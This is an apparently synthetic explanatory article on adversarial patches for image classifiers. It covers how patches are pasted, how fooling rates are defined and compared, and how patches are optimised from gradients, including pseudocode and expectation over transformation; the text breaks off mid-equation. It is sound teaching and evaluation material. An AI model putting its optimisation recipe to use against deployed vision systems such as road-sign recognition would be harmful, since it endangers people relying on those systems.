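# Adversarial patches on image classifiers: how small regions change predictions and how fooling rates are measured

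## Image classifiers and attacks confined to a small region

An adversarial patch is a small, connected region of an image whose pixels an attacker has replaced, leaving the rest unchanged, to make an image classifier give the wrong label. For example, a classifier may label a picture of a cat as a toaster because of an odd coloured square in one corner, even though a person still sees a cat. Research on patches is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. A patch is a type of evasion attack because it alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training.

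### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels for the networks now called VGG. Such an image has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. It passes them through a series of layers, most of which compute weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and set negative results to zero. The weights come from training on labelled images.

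The last of these layers produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for toaster. The probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. If an attacker pushes the toaster logit from 1 to 6 and nothing else moves, toaster gets 71% and cat drops to 26%, although the cat's own score has not changed at all. Lowering the cat logit would also help the attacker, since only the gaps between logits count.

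An attacker can use the gradient to decide which pixels to change. For every pixel value, the gradient gives how fast a chosen score rises or falls as that value changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for the weights during training, also computes them for the pixels.

Most of this research takes its images and class names from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Experiments generally use the subset built for a yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its 2012–2014 edition has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so researchers often measure on the validation images. Each image has one correct label, even when it shows several objects. Some classes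 are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog, so a change in the predicted label can be as large as from cat to toaster or as small as from one terrier to another.

Four families of network recur in the experiments, and VGG is the simplest. It slides small filters over the image, each computing a weighted sum of 3×3 pixels at a time. Two such layers in a row cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7, so adding layers widens the area that can influence a single value. The best versions have 16 to 19 layers with weights, and the last three connect every input to every output.

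GoogLeNet, from the same year, is built from blocks called Inception modules, which run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side and join their outputs. *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) describes the network as a stack of nine of these modules. Its successors, such as Inception v3, are named after the module. ResNet, the subject of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), adds each block's input to its output through a shortcut, which made it practical to train a network of 152 layers.

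Vision transformers do without this sliding of filters. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into squares of, typically, 16×16 pixels and treat the squares as a language model treats words. A 224×224 image yields 196 squares. A convolutional layer, the kind that VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet rely on, combines only neighbouring values. The self-attention layers of a transformer let every square draw on every other one from the start. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues' own word for the squares is "patches". They are ordinary pieces of the picture and have nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

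### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. The standard definition, used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) and most of the literature, also requires the altered image to be so close to the original that the two look identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, they changed the predicted labels of various correctly classified photographs to "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on that scale, less than two of the 255 brightness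 steps in an ordinary digital image.

A patch fails the closeness requirement because anyone can see it, but it still should not mislead a person about the object in the picture. Some other limit has to keep the attacker from pasting in a photograph of something else, and researchers have mostly used three such limits.

The most common one allows a faint change to every pixel. The attacker may alter all the values, but none by more than a small amount ε (the "max norm" or L∞ limit):

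|x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a one-step method for this case, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the error. With ε = 0.007, which for GoogLeNet matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image, the method changed the network's answer for an ImageNet photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

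Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple linear score. If the score has n weights of average size a, and every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·a·n. This shift can be large even when ε is too small to see, because an image can have 150,528 inputs.

Other attacks can change only a limited number of pixels, but those pixels can be anywhere in the image and take any value. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, calls these attacks sparse, unlike dense attacks, which spread over the whole input. In the extreme case, the attack changes one pixel of a 32×32 image, or 0.1% of it.

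A patch attack can also set pixels to any value, but the changed pixels must form one contiguous region. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argued in *Adversarial Patch* that this suits a real attacker better than making changes faint, because many systems run with no human checking each input, and a person who notices a strange sticker may take it for art.

Patches and faint changes are limited in different ways, so one is not simply a stronger version of the other. Turning one pixel from black to white breaks any small ε, and a faint pattern over the whole picture breaks the rule about the region. The two budgets can be roughly compared by adding up how far all the values in a 224×224 colour image may move on the 0-to-1 scale. One brightness step on every value comes to about 590 units. Ten steps, the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used in *Universal adversarial perturbations*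 (2016), come to about 5,900. A 50×50 patch has only 7,500 values, but each can move by as much as 1, so its ceiling is 7,500 units. For a 10×10 patch the ceiling is 300. These totals are a crude guide, since weights differ and deep networks are not linear. Still, a patch that covers a twentieth of the picture can involve more total change than a faint pattern over the whole picture.

### The patch operation

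Placing a patch is a matter of copying pixels, and one line of algebra describes it:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * p

Here x is the original image, p holds the patch's pixel values, and m is a mask of the same size as the image, with 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The star means multiplication pixel by pixel. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, built their attack on this formula, and Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give it as the general definition. (One line of *LaVAN* has a minus sign before the last term. That is a slip, as the paper's numbered equation and its algorithm both have the plus.)

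Take a grey image of 4×4 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a 2×2 checkerboard as the patch for the lower right corner:

```
image x            mask m     patch p            result x'
0.2 0.2 0.3 0.3    0 0 0 0     .   .   .   .     0.2 0.2 0.3 0.3
0.2 0.5 0.6 0.3    0 0 0 0     .   .   .   .     0.2 0.5 0.6 0.3
0.1 0.5 0.6 0.2    0 0 1 1     .   .  1.0 0.0    0.1 0.5 1.0 0.0
0.1 0.1 0.2 0.2    0 0 1 1     .   .  0.0 1.0    0.1 0.1 0.0 1.0
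```

In the top left corner the mask is 0, so the result is (1 − 0) × 0.2 + 0 × p = 0.2, whatever the value of p. In the bottom right corner the mask is 1, so the result is (1 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.0, and the original value has no effect. A patch therefore replaces the pixels it covers and looks the same on every image, whereas a faint perturbation is added to the pixels already there. A sticker in front of a camera likewise hides what is behind it.

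Even when an attacker can choose a patch's values freely, they must be valid pixel values for the patch to be displayed or printed. Karmon and colleagues also tried patches with values outside the range from 0 to 1, which they compared to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Such a patch exists only as numbers fed to the network, so its success rates do not carry over to real images.

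Papers report patch size in pixels or as a share of the image. The share is better for comparing patches across networks whose input sizes differ.

| Patch | Image | Pixels replaced | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 224×224 | 100 of 50,176 | 0.2% |
| 42×42 | 299×299 | 1,764 of 89,401 | 2.0% |
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 2,500 of 50,176 | 5.0% |

*LaVAN* uses a 42×42-pixel patch, which would cover 3.5% of a 224×224 image. A square patch that covers 5% of a square image spans 22% of its width, so a patch can look larger than its share of the area suggests. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average class of the ImageNet competition, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image, about seven times the area of a 5% patch.

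### Goals, knowledge and reach

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels would count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues called the two goals dodging and impersonation. They drew coloured eyeglass frames, covering about 6.5% of a 224×224 image, onto photographs of 20 of the 2,622 celebrities a network could recognise. Every dodging attempt succeeded, as did 91.67% of attempts to impersonate a randomly chosen celebrity. They suspected that some impersonations failed because, with so many classes, other people's classes lie between some attackers and their targets, so the attack must cross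 several class boundaries.

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read the answers, or attack a substitute network, called a surrogate, and hope that the result carries over. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described the surrogate method in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, labels it with the target's answers where possible, trains a surrogate on it and attacks the surrogate. In their black-box test, Brown and colleagues made a patch using four networks and tried it on a fifth, which they had not queried while making the patch. Two "black-box" success rates can therefore come from attackers with quite different access.

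An image-specific patch is computed for one image and must be recomputed for each new one. A universal patch is computed once and pasted onto many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. Sharma and colleagues also use "universal" to mean independent of the model. The terms are clearer if "universal" refers only to images and "transfer" describes an attack that works on a network not used to make it, because a patch can work well across images but poorly across networks, or the reverse.

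Brown and colleagues point out that a targeted patch that must work on all images and in all positions needs to be much larger than an untargeted change to one image at one known spot. Any comparison of patch sizes therefore has to hold fixed whether the attack is targeted, which images it must work on, and where the patch can appear.

### From faint noise to printed stickers

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" that December, in a paper that included altered images a network classified as ostriches. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single gradient step was often enough to fool a network. The changes in these early attacks were faint and digital, and those made to images were tailored to one picture at a time. Two papers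 in 2016 went beyond these limits. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and wore them in front of a camera. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations, which are single faint patterns that change a network's prediction on most images. In 2017, Brown and colleagues combined the two approaches in a printed sticker that made VGG16 classify a photographed banana as a toaster. In 2018, Karmon and colleagues made patches that covered only 2% of the image and did not overlap the main object, though they did not try printing them.

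## How fooling rates are defined and measured

It is easy to tell whether a patch has worked on a single image. Researchers report a percentage for a set of images, and this can range from 25% to 70% for the same patch and network, depending on what they count.

### Five ways to count

Take N test images. For each one, let y be the true label, f(x) the network's label for the clean image, f(x') its label once the patch is in place, and t the label that a targeted attacker wants. With #{…} standing for the number of images that meet a condition, the five common measures are:

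```
fooling ratio              = #{ f(x') ≠ f(x) } / N
clean-correct success rate = #{ f(x) = y and f(x') ≠ y } / #{ f(x) = y }
target success rate        = #{ f(x') = t } / N
robust accuracy            = #{ f(x') = y } / N
accuracy drop              = #{ f(x) = y } / N  −  #{ f(x') = y } / N
```

The fooling ratio comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who measured it for universal perturbations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It is the share of images whose predicted label changes under the attack, whatever the true label. A photograph that the network already misclassified therefore counts as fooled if the attack changes its prediction to another wrong label, or even to the right one. The clean-correct success rate excludes such photographs and measures how often the attack makes the network misclassify images it originally classified correctly. Robust accuracy and accuracy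 drop are calculated over all images, including those the network misclassifies without an attack, so they describe the performance a user would see.

Suppose a network labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attacker then pastes a patch onto all 1,000:

| | Right with the patch | Wrong, label changed | Wrong, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 images right when clean | 280 | 420 | – |
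| 300 images wrong when clean | 20 | 60 | 220 |

Of the 1,000 patched images, 250 get the attacker's target label. The five measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | (420 + 60 + 20) / 1,000 | 50% |
| Clean-correct success rate | 420 / 700 | 60% |
| Target success rate | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |
| Robust accuracy | (280 + 20) / 1,000 | 30% |
| Accuracy drop | 70% − 30% | 40 points |

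The 20 images that the patch happens to correct raise the fooling ratio, shrink the accuracy drop and leave the clean-correct rate alone.

Readers need the underlying counts to convert one of these rates into another. If a paper reports only a fooling ratio of 50% and a clean accuracy of 70% on 1,000 images, then 500 labels changed, but up to 300 of those changes could be on images the classifier had already misclassified. The clean-correct rate, which counts only changes on images that were originally classified correctly, could therefore be anywhere from 200/700 to 500/700, or 29% to 71%.

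*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) avoids this problem with a variant of "adversarial accuracy" in which the attack is applied only to images the network classified correctly. It reports this figure alongside the clean-correct rate. The other images stay wrong, so the 20 accidental corrections don't occur, and the adversarial accuracy in the example is 280/1,000, or 28%. This equals the clean accuracy times the share of correct answers that survive the attack (0.70 × 0.40), so any one of the three figures can be calculated from the other two.

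The drop in accuracy can mislead when networks start with different accuracies on clean images. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten ready-made universal patches of 50×50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and reports results for each one pasted onto 5,000 ImageNet validation images. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, fell from 73.7% accuracy to 54.1%. A ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, fell from 53.5% to 38.5%. The ResNet-50 lost fewer percentage points (15.0 against 19.6) but a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy (28% against 27%). *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) objects on the same grounds to comparing networks by their curves of accuracy against attack strength when the curves start at different accuracies.

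### One name, several rates

Papers use the term "fooling rate" for different measures. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) defines it as Q/P, where P is the number of images that both compared networks classify correctly and Q is the number of those that the attacked network then gets wrong. This is the clean-correct rate on a shared set of images. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks on radar target recognition, also uses the term for the clean-correct rate and cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the formula, although their formula does not include the true label.

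"Attack success rate" (ASR) is used even less consistently. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, use it for the clean-correct rate, while *IAP* (2025) uses it for the target success rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in a review of transfer attacks titled *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use it for the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. In the example, this rate is 70%, but a patch that did nothing would still score 30% because the classifier already mislabels that share of the clean images.

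This problem seems to affect the review's own results. Wang, Ge and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to generate faint perturbations for 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and tested them on other networks. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method scored 7.5% on a vision transformer and 39.7% on an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network probably misclassifies a large share of the 1,000 images without any attack, because it would be surprising if a defended network were five times as easy to fool. The three adversarially trained ResNet-50s in *ImageNet-Patch* misclassified between 36% and 47% of clean images.

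Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use the same formula but first exclude every image whose clean version any of the compared networks misclassifies. On the remaining images, error and clean-correct rate are equal. Using a shared subset is fair to all the networks, but each network's rate then depends on which others are included. Adding a weak network removes images that only the stronger ones classified correctly, and those were probably easier to flip.

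A normalised rate can also be used to measure transfer. It divides the success rate of an attack made on a surrogate and transferred to the target network by the success rate of an attack made directly on the target. If the transferred attack fools the target on 30% of the images and a white-box attack fools it on 60%, the normalised rate is 0.5. This helps distinguish a network that resists transferred attacks from one that is hard to fool with any attack.

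### How wrong the answer has to be

The success rate depends on how strict the criterion is, even when the images, network and patch are fixed. Karmon and colleagues reported success rates at three levels of strictness for 42×42-pixel patches (2% of the image) on Inception v3. In their first experiment, they computed a separate patch for each combination of image, target label and position near a corner, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps. In the second, they made universal patches for 14 target labels and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 images that they had not used to make it.

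| What counts as success | Image-specific, unrestricted values | Universal, unrestricted values | Universal, valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label with at least 90% probability | 79% | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label ranked first | 91% | 89% | 74.1% |
| Any label except the clean prediction | 98% | 100% | 78.9% |

The bottom row is a fooling ratio because it compares the network's predictions with its own labels for the clean images. The number of image-specific trials is slightly uncertain. Karmon and colleagues first mention 100 combinations, then give percentages of "110 configurations". For the strictest level, they first report 79% and later 75 successes out of 100.

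The criterion can also change how attacks compare. When the target label only has to rank first, image-specific and universal patches with unrestricted values have similar fooling rates, at 91% and 89%. The rates differ by 36 points when the network must also assign the label 90% confidence. That gap matters if the system under attack sends uncertain cases to a person, but not if it uses only the top label.

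Top-5 scoring, a looser criterion, is also common. It counts an answer as right if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes, and an attack as successful if the target label is. When Pintor and colleagues tested their patches on GoogLeNet, which they had not used to make the patches, the target label ranked first on 9.0% of images, in the top five on 32.6% and in the top ten on 48.2%. GoogLeNet's accuracy under the patches also rose, from 46.9% at top-1 to 70.2% at top-5. Attack success and accuracy can both rise because the target label and the true label can both be in the top five. Top-5 rates are therefore comparable only with other top-5 rates.

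### Which images, which positions, how much effort

A universal patch can fit the particular images used to make it, so the fooling rate that matters is the one on held-out images. The gap between the two rates may be small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet from 10,000 training images and got a fooling ratio of 80.8% on those images and 78.9% on the validation set. But Karmon and colleagues used only 100 images for each universal patch, and Pintor and colleagues used 20. With so few images, the gap could be larger.

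The fooling rate depends heavily on how patch position is treated. Kimhi and colleagues tested a 50×50 patch at positions across ImageNet validation images. Among the images a ResNet-50 classified correctly without the patch, the patch fooled the model on 39% when placed at random and on 84% when success at any one position counted. The lower rate suits a sticker whose position is left to chance, and the higher rate suits an attacker who can try every position on each image and keep the best.

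Averages over labels also hide large differences. With valid pixel values, Karmon and colleagues' universal baseball patch succeeded on 98% of banana images, and their volcano patch on 6%. An average over only a few target labels can therefore be high or low by chance. Fooling rates vary with the image's true class too. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) computed one faint whole-image pattern for each ImageNet class and reached an average fooling rate of 46% on VGG-16, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

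The fooling rate also depends on how much effort the attacker may spend. For a black-box attack that queries the network, the number of queries is part of the result, since more queries give the attack more chances to succeed. Some white-box attacks similarly gain chances by restarting several times from different points or searching for good settings first. Cinà and colleagues criticise papers for comparing these attacks with less demanding ones without giving both the same amount of computation. Their benchmark counts every forward pass through the network and every gradient computation, and stops all attacks at the same total.

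The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues found what unequal testing can do. They re-ran more than a hundred transfer attacks, comparing those of each type under common settings, and some did not beat the established methods that they were supposed to improve on. Besides reporting the computing cost, they advise testers to:

- save attacked images as ordinary PNG or JPG files before testing, because an attack may depend on fractions of a brightness step that a real image file cannot hold;
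- use the current weights for the standard ResNets, which come from training with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat more robust than the old ones;
- compare attacks with others of the same type.

These recommendations come from work on faint perturbations, but the first two also apply to patches. Two papers that both test "ResNet-50" may be testing different networks, because the weights can differ.

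### Sampling error

A rate from a limited number of images is an estimate. If the images are a random sample, the usual 95% margin around a measured rate p from n images is

margin = ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Brown and colleagues computed each point of their main plot from 400 randomly chosen test images. At a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about 5 percentage points. Two rates near 50%, measured on separate samples of 400, must differ by about 7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

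| Images | Margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points |
| 400 | ± 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ± 1.4 points |
| 50,000 | ± 0.4 points |

For a clean-correct rate, n is the number of images that the network classified correctly without the patch. In the worked example n is 700, so the 60% rate has a margin of error of 3.6 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so by the same formula a single class's rate could easily be off by 14 points. Even so, when the average is 46%, chance alone would put hardly any of the 1,000 classes below 20%. The 77 such classes that Gupta and colleagues found therefore reflect real differences between classes.

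Reusing the same images makes a sample look larger than it is. The *ImageNet-Patch* collection contains 50,000 attacked images, made by applying ten patches to each of 5,000 photographs. If one patch easily changes the prediction for a photograph, the next probably will too. Ten patches are also a small sample of the patches that someone could make. Kimhi and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for their rates by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random 1,000 times and measuring how much the result varies. These intervals account for the overlap between patch positions on one photograph if the bootstrap redraws whole photographs, but they don't reflect how results would vary with other patches.

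### Controls for what any square would do

A patch can cause a misclassification just by hiding part of the image. If it covers a dog's head, the network may fail to recognize the dog for the same reason a person would, regardless of the pattern on the patch. To measure how much the pattern contributes, a tester has to paste something else of the same size in the same places and compare the fooling rates.

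The choice of control depends on the claim. A plain grey square shows the effect of hiding pixels, and a square of random noise adds the effect of a busy, unnatural texture. For a targeted attack, the natural control is a photograph of the target object, because an image with a toaster pasted into it contains a toaster, so the label "toaster" is not clearly wrong. Brown and colleagues used this control and found that the photograph was far less effective than their optimised patch at the same sizes, which is good evidence that optimisation adds something beyond the presence of the object.

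Suppose a grey square of the same size makes 105 of the 700 right answers in the worked example wrong, which is 15%. The patch's fooling rate is 60%, so 45 percentage points are due to its pattern. If the attack includes a search for the best position on each image, the same search must be run for the grey square. Comparing the patch at its best position with the square at an average position would attribute the effect of the search to the pattern.

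*ImageNet-Patch* used random patches as the control across 127 networks. Accuracy under random patches rose almost linearly with clean accuracy, so a network's clean accuracy roughly predicts how much accuracy it loses to a random patch. The relation was looser for optimised patches. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy to the optimised patches, but gave the target label on no more than 0.5% of images. Pintor and colleagues conclude that such networks are vulnerable to untargeted errors but not to targeted ones. However, a patch that merely blocked part of the image would produce much the same pattern, and only the random-patch result for each of those networks could distinguish the two explanations.

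Whole-image perturbations also need a control, even though they don't hide any of the image. Gupta and colleagues put the fooling rate of a random perturbation at 8–10%. Their 46% on VGG-16 is well above that, but a rate of 12% would have been only slightly above the control.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines "attack gain" as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, both measured from the same camera positions. Classifiers often fail on objects seen from far away or from the side even without a patch, and the subtraction removes these errors. Attack gain still includes the effect of covering the object, which could be removed by using a blank patch in the baseline.

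Testing whether an attack produces a chosen wrong label partly controls for errors caused by image damage alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that at the customary limit of 16/255, an untargeted attack can succeed by degrading the image for every network, without exploiting a weakness the networks share. Such damage seldom produces one particular label out of 1,000, so they recommend targeted tests at 16/255 or untargeted tests at the much fainter 4/255. Targeted tests at 4/255 are too strict to be useful, since most attacks then transfer almost 0% of the time. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to patches, where a targeted success rate of 25% is better evidence of the pattern's effect than an untargeted rate of 25%.

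### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

An attack searches for pixel values that fool the network. Success proves that the network can fail on that image, but after an unsuccessful attack it remains possible that a better search would have succeeded. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the network is to attacks of that kind on the tested images, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its real robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports accuracy as an upper bound in its results table, listing "<47%" where the original evaluation of an adversarially trained network gave 47%. Most of the defences in that study withstood the attacks their inventors had used but failed against stronger ones.

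The gap between the bound and the true rate depends on the quality of the search, including software details. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved, with 100% for matching it at every strength. APGD, a well-known attack, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the small images of CIFAR-10. The difference came from details such as the number of restarts. A tester using the second library would have judged the same networks much safer than they were. The benchmark covers attacks that limit the total change to the image, not patch attacks, but Pintor and colleagues warn that patch optimisation can also give misleading results unless it is carefully tuned.

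Transfer tests are weaker still, because a patch's success depends on how similar the surrogate network is to the target. A defended network can resist every patch optimized on other networks but be fooled by the first one optimized on it directly. Pintor and colleagues present their ready-made patches as a quick first check and say that attacking the target network directly would be more accurate. Only a proof can give an upper bound on vulnerability, as certified accuracy does.

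The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test, so a rate from digital pasting is not a lower bound for a printed patch in front of a camera. Yuan and Zhang checked this by attaching printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and photographing them from about 300 viewpoints each. They then predicted the target success rate on the same vision transformer by pasting the patch digitally into matching views. Over all views, the predicted rate of 51.72% was fairly close to the measured 45.26%. But for views from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the predicted rate was 59.85% and the measured rate was 0.19%. At such angles, a flat sticker loses much of its visible pattern, and the digital version kept too much of it.

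## How a patch is computed from a network's gradients

A measured fooling rate depends on how well the attacker searches for pixel values. With white-box access, the usual search works much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch pixels change.

### The optimisation loop

The simplest version makes a patch for one image, one position and one target label:

```
p = random noise, or plain grey
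repeat:
    x' = (1 − m) * x + m * p         paste the patch
    z  = network(x')                 compute the logits
    g  = gradient of the attacker's score with respect to p
    p  = p + step size × g           change the patch
    p  = clip(p, 0, 1)               return to valid colours
until the target label has, say, 90% probability
```

The attacker's score is any number that rises as the attack gets closer to success, such as the target class's logit. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this score with respect to every pixel of the image with the patch pasted in. By the chain rule, the gradient for the patch is that gradient multiplied by the mask m, which is 0 outside the patch, so the pixels there don't change.

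SecML-Torch's *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a worked example for a software library, attacks a vision transformer using a mask that allows changes only in a strip of 20×120 pixels around a sports car's number plate, 4.8% of the image. Starting from the strip's original pixels, ten steps of size 0.01 were enough to make the predicted label wrong. The attack is untargeted and covers only one image, so it shows how the method works but gives no fooling rate.

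This invented example shows one step of the computation. The three-class network gives logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for toaster, and the patch has four grey pixels, each starting at 0.5. The attacker wants the network to predict "toaster" and uses the toaster logit minus the cat logit as the score. The slopes below show how fast each logit rises as a pixel gets brighter, and the step size is 0.1.

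| Pixel | Toaster slope | Cat slope | Difference | Change | New value | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | +4 | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | +4 | −2 | +6 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| D | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the slopes stay constant over the whole step and the dog logit does not change, the toaster logit rises by 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.8, to 4.8. The cat logit falls by 1.7, to 3.3. Toaster's probability rises from 2% to 72%, and cat's is now 16%. Pixel D is left unchanged because brightening it would raise both logits equally.

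Real attacks need many more steps, because the gradients change whenever the pixels do. UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a University of Amsterdam course, makes patches for a ResNet34 in 700 updates, which take a minute or two on a graphics processor. To keep colours valid, it stores a number w of any size for each pixel value and displays (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need clipping. A w of 0 gives 0.5 (mid-grey) and a w of 2 gives 0.98.

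### Choosing what to maximise

The score in the example is the one that Karmon and colleagues used in *LaVAN*. It raises the target's logit and lowers that of the class the network currently prefers:

score = logit of the target − logit of the top class

A common alternative score is the logarithm of the target's probability. Its slope is 1 − p_target for the target's logit and −p_i for the logit of every other class i. At the start of the example, these slopes are +0.98 for toaster, −0.87 for cat and −0.12 for dog, so this score and the difference between two logits push the patch in nearly the same direction. After the update, the slopes are +0.28, −0.16 and −0.12. They shrink as the attack succeeds, whereas the slopes of the logit difference stay constant, which is useful to an attacker who wants 90% confidence. Karmon and colleagues say that working with logits made the search converge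 faster.

Maximizing the probability instead of its logarithm would be a poor choice because the first steps would be about 60 times smaller. The slope of the probability with respect to the toaster logit is p × (1 − p), or about 0.016 at the start.

The algorithm printed in *LaVAN* subtracts the update where it should add it. It also lowers the score of whichever class currently ranks highest while raising the target's score. Once the target ranks highest, the two gradients are identical and cancel, so the patch would stop improving even if the target's probability were only 50%. The paper's equation avoids this by always lowering the score of the class that the network predicted for the clean image. Lowering the highest-scoring class other than the target would also work.

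### Why an image-specific patch fails when it moves

This method works at the exact spot for which it made the patch, and Karmon and colleagues made the target label the top prediction in 91% of their image-specific trials. But when they shifted a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. Patches also failed when moved to another image, unless a border of the original image was copied along with them. The effect of a patch evidently depended on the pixels next to it.

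The loop optimizes a patch only for the position where it is trained. Suppose a filter has the weights +4, −4, +4 and −4 for four pixels in a row. A patch with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 scores 8. If the patch moves one pixel to the right and a grey pixel of 0.5 fills the gap, the filter covers 0.5, 1, 0, 1 and the score drops to −6. Convolutional networks slide each filter across the image, so the filter would match the patch again one pixel further on. However, in most of these networks, some layers move the filter two or more pixels at a time, so a one-pixel shift still changes what later layers receive.

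For an attacker who edits image files, this sensitivity may not matter, but it rules out a sticker.

### Averaging over images, positions and transformations

The solution is to change the placement at every step. Karmon and colleagues drew a random image from a set of 100 and a random position, pasted the patch there, took one gradient step and drew again. They stopped when the target class had at least 90% probability in 30 consecutive draws.

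Suppose brightening pixel A changes the score at rates of +6, −5, +4 and −5 in four placements, and brightening pixel B changes it at a rate of +1 in all four. An attacker who cares only about the first placement would mostly change A. Averaged over all four, A's rate is 0 and B's is +1, so only B gets brighter. In the same way, averaging cancels fine detail that depends on exact alignment and keeps patterns that raise the score in every placement.

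*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the general form of this idea, called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and maximises the average score over it. The attacker cannot compute that average exactly, so each step estimates its gradient from a few randomly drawn transformations.

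Athalye and colleagues used the method to make faint changes to whole images. They altered 1,000 ImageNet validation images, each with its own random target label, so that Inception v3 would still give that label after random scaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, it did so in 96.4% of 1,000 random transformations per image.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" also reports that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. Moving from flat pictures to the surfaces of simulated 3D objects lowered the target success rate to 83.4%, even though the average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large.

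Brown and colleagues adapted this to patches. Their objective is

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

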